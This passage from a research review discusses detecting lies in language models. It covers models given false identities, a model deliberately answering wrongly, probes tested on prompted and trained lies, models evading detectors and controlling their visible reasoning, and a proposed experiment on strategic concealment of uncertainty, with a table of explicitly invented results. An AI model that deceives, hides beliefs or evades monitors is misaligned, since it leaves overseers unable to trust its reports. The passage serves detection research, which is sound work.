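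A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to this identity so firmly that Smith and colleagues think it had come to believe it. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, Gemini almost always stopped roleplaying when told to. In both situations, a false statement by Gemini about its identity would look like a lie but might not be one.

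A third case came from an early version of a dataset in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says they plan to build a weapon, and demands a one-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie told to prevent harm. It then explained that its reply was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal this, so Gemma may have been trying to refuse while following the format instruction.

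Labels in later work often still depend on instructions to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. This shows that the model could have answered correctly, but the goal of deceiving came from the prompt.

*Rift* (2026) goes further by letting the models make up their own lies. In a bluffing game, a model that knew a fact had to make a user believe something false, without being told what. In a comparison game, it helped a teammate with the same fact. A measure computed from the hidden states was higher for every invented lie than for the matching truthful answer. The test covered only the facts on which the models chose to lie, 24 of 35 for Qwen 7B and 11 for Phi-3. The two games also had different instructions, so the measure may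 partly reflect the instruction to mislead.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, checked eight existing probes for this kind of confusion. They collected 8,916 responses from three models that had adopted personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to pick out the falsehoods, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same persona prompt. Some of their success elsewhere may therefore have come from recognising the prompt.

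Cooney and colleagues tried to build better cases by training models to lie and checking that they held the contrary belief. They trained 13 versions of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One kind behaves as though the user is a woman but denies having any information about the user's gender. When translating a sentence into French, it uses the feminine form "je suis allée", so the hidden belief affects what it does. On new tasks of this sort, versions of the older Qwen acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases, and versions of the newer one did so in 78%. Cooney and colleagues found little evidence of such beliefs in most of the earlier trained models they surveyed.

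They then compared the trained lies with lies requested in a prompt. The table gives medians for three detectors. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
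| Probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The kind of probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used was almost useless at its preset threshold, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies above honest answers. It also did badly when the gender behaviour came from a prompt rather than training, so the kind of lie matters as well as its origin. The "did you lie?" probe did well on the prompted version, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline.

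A language model that read the visible reasoning did best on the trained lies, at 0.82. This overstates how well the method works, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. The method may also become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models are better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows when told to.

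Developers might want to use detectors in training as well as for monitoring, but *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that training a model against a detector can teach the model either to be honest or to evade the detector.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

None of these datasets was built to test whether a model withholds uncertainty for a reason. A test of this could vary only the model's incentive to sound sure.

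The model would first answer a set of factual questions under a neutral prompt, and a probe trained on other questions would estimate the probability that each answer is correct. The researcher would then ask for a confidence rating, using several versions of the request that each state a different purpose for the rating. Because the request comes after the answer, it can't alter the hidden states that the probe reads. The internal signal is therefore the same in every version, so any change in the rating must come from the added text.

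One version of the test would reward accurate confidence with a Brier score. Another would reward high confidence, for example by telling the model that a reader discards any answer rated below 80 and that it earns a point for every answer the reader keeps. A third would use the same rule but add that the reader already knows which answers are right and will keep only those, so inflating a rating would gain nothing. The researcher would also run the Brier version on the same model as it was before preference training.

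The table shows invented results that would fit each explanation. Each cell gives two average ratings, the first for answers the probe scores as likely right and the second for answers it scores as likely wrong.

| Explanation | Earlier stage, accuracy pays | Final model, accuracy pays | Final model, high confidence pays | Final model, reader already knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout failure | 80 / 79 | 86 / 85 | 93 / 92 | 93 / 92 |
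| Learned suppression | 75 / 40 | 92 / 84 | 94 / 86 | 94 / 86 |
| Strategic concealment | 75 / 40 | 88 / 35 | 92 / 88 | 88 / 35 |

Under readout failure, the ratings barely differ between the two groups in any version, even if a reward for confidence raises them all. Under learned suppression, the gap between the groups is 35 points before preference training and 8 afterwards, whatever the incentive. Under strategic concealment, the final model's ratings differ by 53 points when it is rewarded for accuracy but by only 4 when it is rewarded for high confidence, and the gap between the groups returns when the reader can't be misled.

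If it did not return, the model might just be following a prompt that seems to call for high numbers. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), which reports experiments with an automated trading system that reports to a compliance department, makes the underlying point that even if a model prefers a false report, the reason may not be that the report will mislead the recipient. The version with the informed reader tests for that reason directly.

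Several other precautions follow from earlier results. Since even irrelevant remarks in a prompt can raise stated confidence, every version of the prompt should have added text of similar length and tone. To reduce the chance of role-play, the incentive should arise from an ordinary task, and the researcher should check whether the model treats the situation as plausible. The researcher should also collect ratings in more than one format, because a model that does not separate the groups on a numerical scale might do so in words or by declining to answer. A classifier fitted to the output scores should again serve as a baseline for the probe.

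Results should be reported separately for each model. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) collected 5,040 responses from seven models on software tasks and compared neutral prompts with prompts that added a reward or pressure. The direction of the change differed between models, so an average could hide opposite changes.

Averages would also hide concealment that is rare within one model. If 10 answers in 10,000 had ratings inflated by 50 points each, the average would rise by only 0.05 points. The experiment can therefore detect a general tendency to conceal uncertainty, but finding occasional cases would require rating the same answers many times, mostly in situations where sounding sure would benefit the model most.

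Finding a strategic pattern would not show where it came from. The model could have learned it from human examples in pretraining or from preference training, or it could be responding to a cue in the prompt. Running all the versions at every stage of training, and rewriting the incentives in forms the model is unlikely to have seen, would help distinguish these explanations.
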